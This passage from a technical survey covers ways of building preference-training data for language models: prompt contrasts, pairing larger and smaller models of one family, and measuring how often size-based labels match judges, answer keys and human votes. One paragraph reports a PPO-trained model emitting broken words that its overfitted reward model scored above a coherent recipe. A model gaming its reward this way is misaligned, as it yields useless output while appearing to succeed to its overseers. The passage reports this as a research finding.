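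On helpfulness prompts, the model trained on the 7-billion-parameter model's pairs also wrote longer replies, averaging 118 tokens against 35 for the judge-labelled version and 34 for context distillation. Yang and colleagues note that longer replies may be more helpful, but some of the 85% win rate on helpfulness may come from GPT-4's bias toward longer replies, as with ALMoST's Faithful prompt.

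### Fixing the label before writing the second answer

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) changed the order of the steps. The model writes one answer, and the method picks a label for the second, "more preferred" or "less preferred". The model then sees the first answer and writes a second to fit the label, making it better or worse than the first in named respects such as accuracy or completeness. Because the second answer is based on the first, the developer has more control over how they differ.

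Shen and colleagues had PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, write pairs for three tasks (question answering, general requests and summaries) and trained four small reward models on each set. In all 12 combinations of task and reward model, training on RLCD's pairs led to better predictions of the test labels than training on judge-labelled pairs, by 2 to 10.5 percentage points. So the advantage of a prompt contrast can persist when a larger model writes the data. RMBoost did better than RLCD in seven combinations, worse in four and the same in one, and all but one of the gaps were smaller than 1.3 points.

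Naming the ways in which the answers should differ helped. When Shen and colleagues replaced the list of these ways with general words such as "good" and "bad", the question-answering accuracy of a reward model trained on a mix of human and synthetic pairs fell from 68.0% to 63.7%.

RMBoost also reintroduces a judge as an optional check. The judge rejected about 25% of RMBoost's pairs but under 5% of RLCD's. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to RLCD changing only one aspect at a time. Another possible reason is that a deliberately bad answer is easier to recognise than a slightly damaged one. Leaving out the check lowered performance by at most 1.2 points. RMBoost used about 30% more tokens than RLCD, and with both methods the chosen answer tended to be longer.

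Prompt orderings are still in use. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In some training pairs, the preferred answer was written with a rubric in the prompt and the other without one. In the rest, the model's current answers are preferred to those from earlier in its training. The model is rewarded when its rubric helps a small, fixed judge score the preferred answer higher. A model trained with these rubrics averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1.

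### When one bad example is not enough

Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, apply the contrast to single tokens instead of whole answers. They train models on mathematics and logic puzzles, where a program can check the final answer. After the model has written a solution $y$ to a problem $x$, they put a hint in its prompt, either a correct worked solution $h_c$ or a wrong one $h_w$, and compare how probable each token becomes:

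$$
e_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, h_c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, h_w, y_{<t})
$$

A positive value favours the token and a negative value counts against it. Both hints appear in the same template, which presents even the wrong solution as correct. This follows RLCD's second rule as closely as possible, and Pan and colleagues show why the rule matters. When they compared a prompt containing a correct hint with one containing no hint, the log-probabilities of style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore" moved by 0.263 on average, but those of numbers and mathematical symbols moved by only 0.083, so most of what the extra text changed was the model's style. Subtracting the effect of a wrong hint in the same template removed much of this imbalance.

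The wrong hint may contain a different error from the model's solution, because wrong solutions tend to vary more than correct ones. In that case, the hint doesn't support the model's mistaken steps, and the contrast may not penalize them.

To test the worst case, Pan and colleagues took only incorrect solutions and paired each with the single wrong hint that an LLM judge found least similar to it. Averaged over the whole solution, the signal had the wrong sign in 51% of these cases, so it encouraged a wrong answer about as often as it discouraged one. Averaging the probabilities over several sampled wrong hints brought the rate below 8%, but that drop overstates the benefit of averaging because the hints were no longer chosen to be as dissimilar as possible. For correct solutions, a single random wrong hint gave the right sign 98.9% of the time.

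Training results give a fairer measure. Using one wrong hint instead of several lowered Qwen3-4B's average score from 78.4% to 76.8% in mathematics and from 68.2% to 64.4% on logic puzzles. RLCD's helpfulness data may have a similar weakness, since it uses a single negative description to represent every way of being unhelpful.

Even with several hints, Pan and colleagues use the answer checker to decide whether to reward or penalise a token, and use the contrast only to adjust how strongly. When they removed this safeguard, scores fell to 75.7% in mathematics and 62.4% on the puzzles, a larger drop than going back to one wrong hint caused.

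## Pairs from a larger and a smaller model of one family

The simplest ordering by size needs only two generators, a larger and a smaller model of one family, which answer the same prompts. It uses fewer generators than ALMoST, which ranks five, and unlike RLCD, it doesn't require writing contrasting descriptions. The main decision is which two models to use.

### An early version with OpenAI's models

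Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, ranked three OpenAI models, with GPT-4 first, ChatGPT second and InstructGPT last. They based the order on benchmark results rather than parameter counts. On AlpacaEval, a test of 805 instructions with GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 beat InstructGPT 95.3% of the time and ChatGPT 83.5% of the time, and ChatGPT beat InstructGPT 89.4% of the time. Always labeling GPT-4's answer as better than InstructGPT's should therefore contradict the judge in only about one pair in twenty, although GPT-4 was judging its own answers. Xu and colleagues estimated that having GPT-4 judge every pair would cost $150,000 for a dataset of five million examples.

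Xu and colleagues added answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 to the InstructGPT answers in Alpaca's training data. They first trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's answers. They then continued its training in several ways and compared each result with a LLaMA model that had imitated GPT-4's answers from the start. The table shows the share of comparisons that each version won on AlpacaEval and on 218 prompts from the WizardLM test set. GPT-4 judged both.

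| Further training | AlpacaEval | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of SFT on GPT-4's answers | 53.2% | 47.2% |
| One pass of DPO, GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 58.7% | 51.9% |
| Three passes of SFT on GPT-4's answers | 62.1% | 48.1% |
| Three passes of SFT, then one of DPO | 66.5% | 62.5% |

One pass of DPO did somewhat better than one pass of further SFT. DPO also helped after three passes of SFT, when the model had little left to gain from imitation, but Xu and colleagues don't report a fourth pass of SFT for comparison.

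They compared further SFT with DPO on Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on GPT-4's answers. More SFT on GPT-4's answers slightly lowered Orca's AlpacaEval win rate against ChatGPT, from 50.8% to 50.4%. DPO on pairs that ranked GPT-4's answers above InstructGPT's raised it to 55.0%. On the WizardLM test set, the two methods tied at 51.0%.

When Xu and colleagues applied DPO to raw LLaMA, however, every resulting model lost on AlpacaEval to the one that had imitated GPT-4. The win rate was 45.2% with GPT-4 over InstructGPT, 41.6% with GPT-4 over ChatGPT and 32.8% with ChatGPT over InstructGPT. Xu and colleagues suggest that the first pairing did best because it had the fewest false labels. False labels can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT over InstructGPT should have had fewer of them than GPT-4 over ChatGPT, going by the AlpacaEval win rates, yet it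 did much worse. It was the only pairing without GPT-4's answers on the chosen side, so the quality of the chosen answers probably mattered too.

Xu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the same kind of pairs and then applied PPO, as in ALMoST and RLCD, but the resulting language model won none of its comparisons. When asked to make a fried rice recipe vegan, it produced a string of broken words, which the reward model scored at 34.6, compared with 22.2 for a coherent recipe. Xu and colleagues believe that the reward model had overfitted to superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. Reward models from OpenAssistant, an outside project, kept the text coherent, but the results still lost to plain SFT. DPO worked on the pairs without an outside reward model.

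### Two small models and a larger learner

The chosen answers in these experiments came from models much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so DPO may have been just another way to copy them. Geng and colleagues took both answers from small models instead, and used them to train a larger one. Their best recipe had four steps:

1. Take the 271,000 prompts behind Tülu 3's preference data and remove about 6,000 duplicates, which leaves 264,806.
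2. Have Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, answer each prompt. These are the chosen answers.
3. Have Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, the next model down in the family, answer the same prompts. These are the rejected answers.
4. Train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 before preference tuning, with one pass of DPO. The loss divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so that long answers don't count for more.

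Geng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the penalty strength $\beta$ and the amount of data. Training on a subset of the pairs usually worked slightly better than training on all of them. They then ran the best configuration with five random seeds and reported the best run, as Tülu 3's developers had done for their own model.

Much larger models, among them Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote many of the answers in the original Tülu 3 data. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer. The chosen answers averaged 4.44 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, compared with 3.98 for the answers from Qwen 2.5 3B. Generating the small models' answers took about 6% of the computation.

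Geng and colleagues tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks, four of which are in the table. GSM8K has school-level word problems, MATH has competition problems, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval 2 is a newer version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. The second column shows the average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers.

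| Preference data | Chosen model's average | GSM8K | MATH | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 76.0 | 31.2 | 46.8 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 52.1 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 54.2 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 57.7 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 original, GPT-4o labels | several models | 84.2 | 42.6 | 56.1 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

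The data from the best pair of small models matched the original data. Its lead of 0.4 points means little, since both figures come from the best of several runs and both datasets average 66.1 without AlpacaEval 2. Coding scores changed little with any of the four datasets. They fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but on a stricter version of the test they rose by one to two points with all but the smallest pair.

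Qwen 2.5 3B, one of the chosen models, had about the same average score as the model in training but scored twice as high on MATH (63.1 against 31.2), so the model in training had a lot to learn from it there. Pairing 1.5B over 0.5B gives better evidence that a model can learn from a weaker one. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model scored 66.2, almost ten points below the model in training, which still improved from 76.0 to 79.8. On MMLU, the 1.5B model scored 59.7, and the model in training improved from 66.1 to 67.4.

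Geng and colleagues also read some of the pairs from the best dataset and found no single difference common to all of them. On some mathematics and coding prompts, the 3B model was right and the 1.5B model was wrong. On questions of fact, the 3B model sometimes gave more detail. On some prompts that allow a short reply, the 3B model worked through the problem step by step while the smaller model wrote only the answer.

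### The same pairs with a judge's labels

Geng and colleagues also ran the comparison that was missing for ALMoST by having GPT-4o relabel their best dataset. GPT-4o agreed with about four in five of the size-based labels. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, against 63.4 with the size-based labels. The GPT-4o labels led to a higher score on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) and a lower one on MATH (40.6 against 42.6).

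The judge's labels had their clearest disadvantage on AlpacaEval 2. The model trained on them wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o tends to rate long answers higher, and the benchmark's length correction penalises the extra length. So for these two models, a judge added cost without improving the average. However, it chose between only two answers per prompt, both from small models. A judge can help more when it picks the best of many answers.

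The recipe also worked on a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Training it on prompts from its own preference dataset, with answers from the same two Qwen models, raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0. The original OLMo 2 preference data, built in nearly the same way as Tülu 3's, gave 54.8. Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with SimPO, a method that uses no reference model. It reached 62.4, one point less than with DPO.

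### Which two sizes to pair

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which form 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each pair, using 100,000 prompts. To measure the average quality gap between the two models in a pair, they had GPT-4o score samples of every model's answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The gap between the 3B and 1.5B models was already larger than that.

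Larger models were not always a better choice. Of the 21 pairs, only 72B with 32B and 72B with 14B left the trained model worse than it was before preference tuning. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect this did harm because both answers were much better than the trained model's own, so training pushed it away from good behaviour.

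The quality of the chosen answers also mattered. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the model in training, brought smaller gains than the quality gap within the pairs would predict. Once the model that wrote the chosen answers was about as good as the one in training, using a better one added little. SFT helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and SFT on the 72B model's answers improved the model less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. Another round of SFT may have had less to add because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through SFT on answers from people and strong models.

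### Olmo 3: 32 billion parameters over 0.6 billion

Geng and Ivison also worked on Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The family includes Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both kinds were trained on pairs in which the chosen answer came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected answer from Qwen 3 0.6B.

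For the Think models, the developers tried more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B after the first round of SFT, but it made the model worse. They could still use this text by pairing it with something much poorer, which is why they chose such a small model for the rejected side. Pairing by model size was also more practical, because the judge-based method behind Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 needs answers from a varied pool of models, and *Olmo 3* notes that few models with openly readable reasoning were available.

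The resulting dataset, Dolci Think DPO, has 200,000 prompts. About a third cover chat and following precise instructions, and roughly a tenth each cover mathematics, coding and science. Most of the rest come from general collections. The developers removed chosen answers that were on irrelevant topics or in which the model identified itself as another company's product. They didn't filter the rejected answers, reasoning that a faulty one might make the contrast more useful.

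Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, are long and take a lot of compute to train on. The developers therefore compared prompt mixtures using short answers without reasoning, and generated traces only for the three best mixtures. They also varied the amount of data, because stopping early proved important.

The next table shows scores before and after the DPO stage for the 32-billion-parameter models. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and IFEval checks whether a model follows exact instructions.

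| Benchmark | Think, before DPO | Think, after DPO | Instruct, before DPO | Instruct, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 8.2 | 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 30.6 | 51.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 42.2 | 69.7 |

The Think columns are more informative here because all of the Think model's preference pairs were labelled by model size. The model improved by about four to six points on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, at a stage where imitating the model that supplied the chosen answers had done harm. It lost three points on IFEval, and the 7-billion-parameter Think model lost two. Reinforcement learning later raised the larger model's IFEval score to 89.0. These figures show how much the preference stage changed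 the scores, but not whether a judge's labels would have improved them more.

The Instruct gains are larger but harder to attribute. Dolci Instruct DPO has 259,922 prompts and combines pairs labelled by GPT-4.1 with pairs from the same two Qwen models, now with reasoning switched off. It also contains 10,000 longer conversations, and the developers took steps to keep answers short.

To make the judged pairs, the developers first updated the older method by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers. The new pairs did no better than the old OLMo 2 data, and sometimes did worse. The developers attribute this to most of the new models being very capable, which left little difference between chosen and rejected answers. Although a judge was reading the answers, they then made sure that every set included some from weaker models. They also took the worst answer in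 each set as the rejected one, instead of just a lower-scoring one. *Olmo 3* describes these changes as critical, and reports that judged and size-labelled pairs then brought complementary gains.

Olmo 3's success with this pair of models may not carry over to other settings. Curci and colleagues used the same pair to train other models, preferring Qwen 3 32B's answers to Qwen 3 0.6B's, and got worse results than with judge-ranked answers from many models.

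### A stronger chosen model for reasoning

If the gap between a 3B and a 1.5B model is already wide enough, taking the chosen answers from a larger model should add little. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on reasoning traces in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained the reasoning model Nemotron-8B on 16,500 mathematics problems. The rejected trace always came from the 3-billion-parameter model of another family, s1.

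The first pairs took the chosen response from s1 7B and the rejected one from s1 3B. Both models were far weaker than Nemotron-8B, the model being trained. On AIME 2024, s1 3B scored 4.8, s1 7B 18.5 and Nemotron-8B 61.0. DPO on these pairs still improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics. The gain was similar to that from DPO on pairs of traces by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, in which one trace reached the correct answer and the other didn't. SFT on the s1 7B traces made Nemotron-8B worse, though SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 traces improved it.

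Lee and colleagues then used stronger models for the chosen traces and kept s1 3B for the rejected ones. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120b, rated the traces from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The two shown below are whether each step follows from the one before and whether the trace sticks to the values and conditions given in the problem.

| Chosen model | Its own AIME 2024 score | Gap in step-by-step logic | Gap in fidelity to the problem |
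|---|---|---|---|
| s1 7B | 18.5 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| s1 14B | 34.8 | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| Nemotron-4B | 56.5 | 1.77 | 1.68 |
| Nemotron-8B | 61.0 | 2.01 | 1.70 |
| s1 32B | 55.0 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| Nemotron-49B | 60.4 | 2.08 | 1.77 |

Stronger chosen models made little difference to Nemotron-8B's mathematics scores. Lee and colleagues think the model was already so good at mathematics that it had little room to improve. Its scores on programming and on science and other academic questions rose as the chosen model became stronger, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

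They attribute this rise to the widening quality gap, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen traces' quality. Because the rejected model is fixed, better chosen traces also widen the gap. The gap in step-by-step logic also levels off at about 2.0 with Nemotron-8B as the chosen model. Nemotron-49B widens it by only 0.07, although it scores far higher than Nemotron-8B outside mathematics (77.0 against 57.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU). Some of the benefit may therefore come from what the larger model knows.

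The results also show why an ordering by size should stay within one family. Nemotron-4B's traces had a wider lead over s1 3B's than s1 14B's did on both qualities in the table, although Nemotron-4B has less than a third of s1 14B's parameters. A rule that always favoured the larger model would have ranked these two incorrectly on mathematics.

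## How often the ordering agrees with people, judges and answer keys

How often the weaker model writes the better answer depends on what "better" means. An LLM judge rates the whole answer, an answer key covers only the final result, and a person may care about tone or layout as much as correctness. Frequent agreement between the ordering and an LLM judge is only weak evidence that the ordering agrees with people.

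When a dataset uses just two models, the size label always ranks the larger model's answer first. Its agreement rate is then the share of prompts on which the judge or person prefers that answer. So any head-to-head comparison of two models also tests the label.

### LLM judges

The most direct measurement is GPT-4o's relabelling of the Qwen 2.5 pairs from Geng and colleagues, which matched 80.5% of the size labels.

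Xu and colleagues relied on less direct evidence for OpenAI's models. The rates, from 83.5% for GPT-4 over ChatGPT to 95.3% for GPT-4 over InstructGPT, come from the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, so they describe answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, not to the prompts used in training. GPT-4, not people, compared the answers, although Xu and colleagues define one model as superior to another if people would be expected to prefer its answers.

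### Answer keys

When a question has a known answer, the ordering can be checked against an answer key without relying on anyone's opinion. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* includes an audit of seven sets of answer pairs labelled by model size. It calls a pair separable when exactly one of the two answers matches the key, since the key can't rank two right answers or two wrong ones. The reasoning questions came from GSM8K, and the search questions came from MuSiQue, where each question takes several lookups to answer.

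| Task | Models | Separable pairs | Label right on these | Only the smaller model right, share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search-R1, 7B over 3B | 21.3% | 88.2% | 2.5% |
| Search | Qwen 3, 4B over 1.7B | 19.2% | 89.0% | 2.1% |
| Search | AceSearcher, 7B over 3B | 20.8% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| Search | Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 17.6% | 89.1% | 1.9% |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, 7B over 1.5B | 23.6% | 66.3% | 8.0% |
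| Reasoning | Qwen 3, 4B over 1.7B | 20.3% | 66.8% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning | Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 18.8% | 66.7% | 6.3% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Only about a fifth of the labels could be checked against the key. In most of the other pairs both answers were wrong, yet the label marks one of them as chosen. That may be useful if one wrong answer is closer to correct than the other, but the key doesn't show which is closer.

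The Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 pairs appear under both tasks, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference between search and reasoning. With the same two Qwen models, the label was right on 89.0% of the separable search pairs and 66.8% of the separable reasoning pairs.

The researchers prepared the data differently for the two tasks. For search, they removed badly formatted answers from the larger model but kept those from the smaller one, which makes the label more likely to be right. The removals can't have mattered much for Search-R1, where 7,997 of 8,000 pairs remained and the label was right 88.2% of the time. Keeping the smaller model's badly formatted answers may have mattered more.

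A benchmark lead doesn't reveal how accurate the labels are. If $s$ is the separable share and $a$ the label's accuracy on those pairs, the larger model's lead in correct answers is

$$
sa - s(1-a) = s(2a-1).
$$

For Search-R1 this gives $0.213 \times 0.764$, or 16.3 percentage points. A lead of seven points could come from labels that are 67% accurate on a fifth of the pairs, or from perfect labels on 7% of them. If every inseparable pair counts as half right, the label's overall score is 50% plus half the lead, which is 57% or 58% for the search sets and 53% or 54% for the reasoning sets.

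The exact rates call for some caution because the larger models' leads in the audit differ from their leads in test scores. On GSM8K, they led by 10 to 13 points on the test but 6 to 8 in the audit. On MuSiQue, they led by 5 to 7 points on the test but 14 to 16 in the audit. Differences in the questions and the marking may explain this. For example, if the audit's exact matching rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, it would have added errors unrelated to model size.

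### From a judge to a person

To put their 80.5% in context, Geng and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm's estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Combining the two rates gives a rough idea of how often the size label would agree with a person, but the rates come from different data. The 80.5% is for GPT-4o on answers from two small Qwen models, while the 65% is for the older GPT-4 on answers from other models in 2023.

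Suppose that every comparison has a winner. Let $a$ now be the share of pairs on which the judge contradicts the label (19.5%), $b$ the share on which a person contradicts the judge (35%), and $c$ the share on which both happen. When both happen, the person is back on the label's side. The label and the person therefore agree on a share of

$$
1 - a - b + 2c.
$$

If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, $c = ab$, which is about 6.8%, and the label agrees with people 59% of the time. If they never fall on the same pair, $c = 0$ and agreement is 45.5%, worse than a coin flip. If the person disagrees with the judge every time the judge disagrees with the label, $c$ is 19.5% and agreement is 84.5%. The two published rates are consistent with any agreement rate from 45.5% to 84.5%.

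The actual figure could be above or below 59%. When two answers are almost equally good, the judge and the person both choose nearly at random, so both kinds of disagreement become more common on the same pairs, which raises the figure. But the judge may disagree with the label mainly when the smaller model's answer is clearly better. People would then tend to side with the judge, and agreement would fall towards the lower limit.

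The 65% may also be too low for a good judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports 80%, which would give 68% if errors were independent.

### Human votes

Few studies have directly tested how often people agree with these orderings, and Anthropic's 2021 comparisons of different model sizes are still among the clearest. ALMoST's 65.2% is for a reward model trained on filtered labels, not the labels themselves. No published study appears to have asked people to judge pairs from a size-labelled dataset made with 2025 or 2026 models while controlling for style.

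The closest substitute is Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its ratings are Bradley–Terry coefficients for predicting wins, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe them, so the gap between two ratings can be turned into a probability. On the scale the site uses, a model rated $d$ points above another should win with probability

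$$
p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.
$$

The table applies this to ratings from October 2025, published in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025).

| Family | Larger over smaller | Rating gap | Implied agreement with the size label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 110B over 4B | 153 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B over 8B | 119 | 66% |
| Gemma 2 | 27B over 2B | 96 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 | 27B over 4B | 78 | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B over 1B | 54 | 58% |
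| Llama 3.1 | 405B over 70B | 43 | 56% |
| Gemma 3 | 27B over 12B | 30 | 54% |
| Gemma 2 | 27B over 9B | 25 | 54% |

These rates are much lower than those from LLM judges. Even between the largest and smallest Llama 3.1 models, which differ fiftyfold in size, voters would prefer the smaller model's answer about a third of the time. Geng and colleagues also trained on answers from Llama 3.2 3B paired with answers from 1B. The two models' ratings have margins of error of 12 and 13 points, so agreement for that pairing is probably between 55% and 60%. The Qwen 2.5 models behind their best dataset don't appear in the ranking.

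The votes also provide a rough check on the 83.5% for GPT-4 over ChatGPT. The first public version of GPT-4 was rated 1299, and a late version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, was rated 1222. That gap implies that people would prefer GPT-4's answer about 61% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts differ and Xu and colleagues used an earlier ChatGPT, but the 22-point difference suggests that GPT-4 favoured its own answers or was more decisive than people.

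Ties explain part of the gap between votes and judges. Voters on the site can choose "tie" or "both bad", and rating methods usually count a tie as half a win for each model. Suppose three votes in ten are ties and the larger model's implied rate is 58%. The larger model wins 43% of all votes and loses 27%, so it wins 61% of the votes that pick a winner. A judge forced to choose would be closer to 61%.

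Style control also changes what the ratings mean. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site at the time, introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for answer length and for the number of headings, bold passages and list items. In simplified form, the probability that voters prefer model A becomes

$$
\sigma\big(b_A - b_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big),
$$

where $b$ is a model's rating, $z$ lists the style measurements of its answer and $\gamma$ is how strongly each one sways voters. The ratings then estimate which model people would prefer if the two answers had the same style. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell in the ranking after this adjustment, and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In those cases, the small models' style had been hiding part of the advantage of size.

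Arena has a separate page for scores without style control, so its standard ratings probably adjust for style. The answers in a preference dataset keep their original style, so if the larger model writes longer answers and people like them, the label will agree with people more often than the adjusted ratings imply.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of better data, 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, each with a vote. The version catalogued in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* has 128,287 comparisons among 53 models. A researcher could take the votes between two sizes of one model family, count how often people chose the larger model, and then repeat the count using only pairs of answers of similar length. There may be few votes for any one pair of models, and different pairs almost never share prompts.

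### A simple model of the error rate

The pattern in these figures follows from the fact that a model's answers vary in quality. Suppose that the larger model's answers have mean quality $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and the smaller model's have $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$. If both are normally distributed and independent, the difference between two answers is also normal, with mean $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$. The label is right whenever that difference is positive, which happens with probability

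$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right).
$$

RLCD's formula for prompt labels is the special case in which both standard deviations are one. On a five-point scale like GPT-4o's, take 0.8 for each. This value is only an illustration, but it shows how the rate changes with the quality gap:

| Quality gap | Label right | Label right, shared difficulty | Agreement with a noisy reader |
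|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 73% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 89% | 73% |
| 2.0 | 96% | 99% | 89% |

The third column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the quality of the two models' answers, since some prompts are hard for both. The difference between the answers then varies less, so the label is right more often. The last column goes back to independent answers but adds a reader who misjudges the quality of each by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 0.8. At a gap of one point, 81% of the labels are right, but this reader agrees with only 73% of them. Some of the disagreement between size labels and people must therefore come from people's misjudgments, and counting all of it as label error would overstate how often the labels are wrong.

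For the formula to give the 80.5% that Geng and colleagues measured, the gap must be about 0.97, or about 0.69 with shared difficulty. Real answers are not normally distributed, especially in mathematics, where most are either right or wrong. The model also assumes that wins and losses are symmetrical, so any positive gap makes the label right more than half the time. That may not be true in practice.

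### When the larger model's answer is better

According to the formula, the label becomes more reliable when the average gap grows or the answers vary less. Parameter counts help only to the extent that they predict that gap, and for models of similar size they often don't. In the October 2025 ratings, Qwen1.5 110B was only seven points above the 72B version, which implies an expected win rate of 51%. Larger models still rank above smaller ones in most families in the November 2026 ranking from Arena (2026), which is based on 9.2 million votes. The order holds without exception across six sizes of Qwen1.5 and three sizes each of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

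The results for Granite 4.2, a family from IBM, are less clear. Its 8B model is one place above its 3B model overall, but the 3B model is 14 places higher in a second ranking from Arena (2026), limited to software and IT prompts. Some reversals are probably noise. Code Llama 34B ranks above the 70B version in 2026, but a year earlier the 70B model had the higher rating, based on only 308 votes.

The models in a pair should share a training recipe as well as a family name, because differences in training can partly or fully offset differences in size. In October 2025, Gemma 3 4B was rated 1281, about level with the 1276 of Gemma 2 27B, an older model with almost seven times as many parameters. In 2026 the smaller model still ranks slightly higher. Later training can have a similar effect within a generation. Google's own Gemma 2 9B was rated 1251, while a version that outside researchers had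 tuned with SimPO was rated 1267, which closed more than half the gap to the 27B.

A larger model can be worse than a smaller one from a different family. Curci and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B clearly outperforms Qwen1.5 4B on benchmarks, though it has half the parameters. Human votes on LMArena also favored the Gemma model, which was rated 1180 in October 2025 against 1088 for the Qwen model. That gap implies a 63% win rate for Gemma. Always choosing the larger model's answer would therefore match people only 37% of the time, so reversing every label would improve the dataset.

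Curci and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted answers from many model families. They ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of size, using three benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics and coding. They then sorted the models into high, middle and low tiers and drew the two answers in each pair from different tiers. This is still a capability ordering, since nobody reads the individual answers, but it needs benchmarks that resemble the training prompts.

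The prompts matter as well, because a stronger model gives better answers only on tasks that need its extra ability. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) examined 1,000 votes between Llama 3 70B and the three top-ranked models, scoring each prompt on criteria such as whether it required technical accuracy or concerned a real-world application. Llama 3 won about half the time on easy prompts, which met few of the criteria, and about 40% of the time on hard ones, which met many. A rule that always preferred the top-ranked models would therefore have been no better than chance on the easy prompts and right about 60% of the time on the hard ones. The models came from different companies, so this is evidence about ability in general more than about size.

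The ordering agrees with people even less often on questions of taste. *VisionArena*, a collection of 230,000 conversations between people and models that can read images, includes votes on open-ended requests such as captions and jokes. Style strongly influenced those votes, and some models tuned for style did much better on these requests than on other kinds. A larger model has no obvious advantage on them unless its developers also gave it the style that voters like.

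Harder tasks don't always make the labels more accurate, as the difference between search and reasoning in the answer-key audit shows. On the GSM8K questions, only the smaller model was right in 6% to 8% of pairs. Either model may often slip in arithmetic with several steps, while finding a chain of facts may depend more on abilities that only the larger model has, though the audit didn't test this explanation. When larger models do no better on average, the labels are no better than chance, and when they do worse, as on some safety tests, most of the labels are wrong.

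## Why training can work when many labels are wrong

When GPT-4o relabelled Geng and colleagues' best dataset, it reversed about a fifth of the labels, yet the average score of the model trained on the new labels changed by only half a point. This is partly because wrong labels cancel only some of the right ones. Two pairs that differ in the same way but have opposite labels push the model in opposite directions. If two thirds of the labels are right and all pairs push equally hard, the wrong third cancels half of the right ones, leaving a third of the total push. This arithmetic doesn't show that the remaining push leads to better answers, or that a model can learn from chosen answers that are worse than its own.

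### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues call their answer the delta learning hypothesis. It holds that for a given model there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, that meet two conditions:

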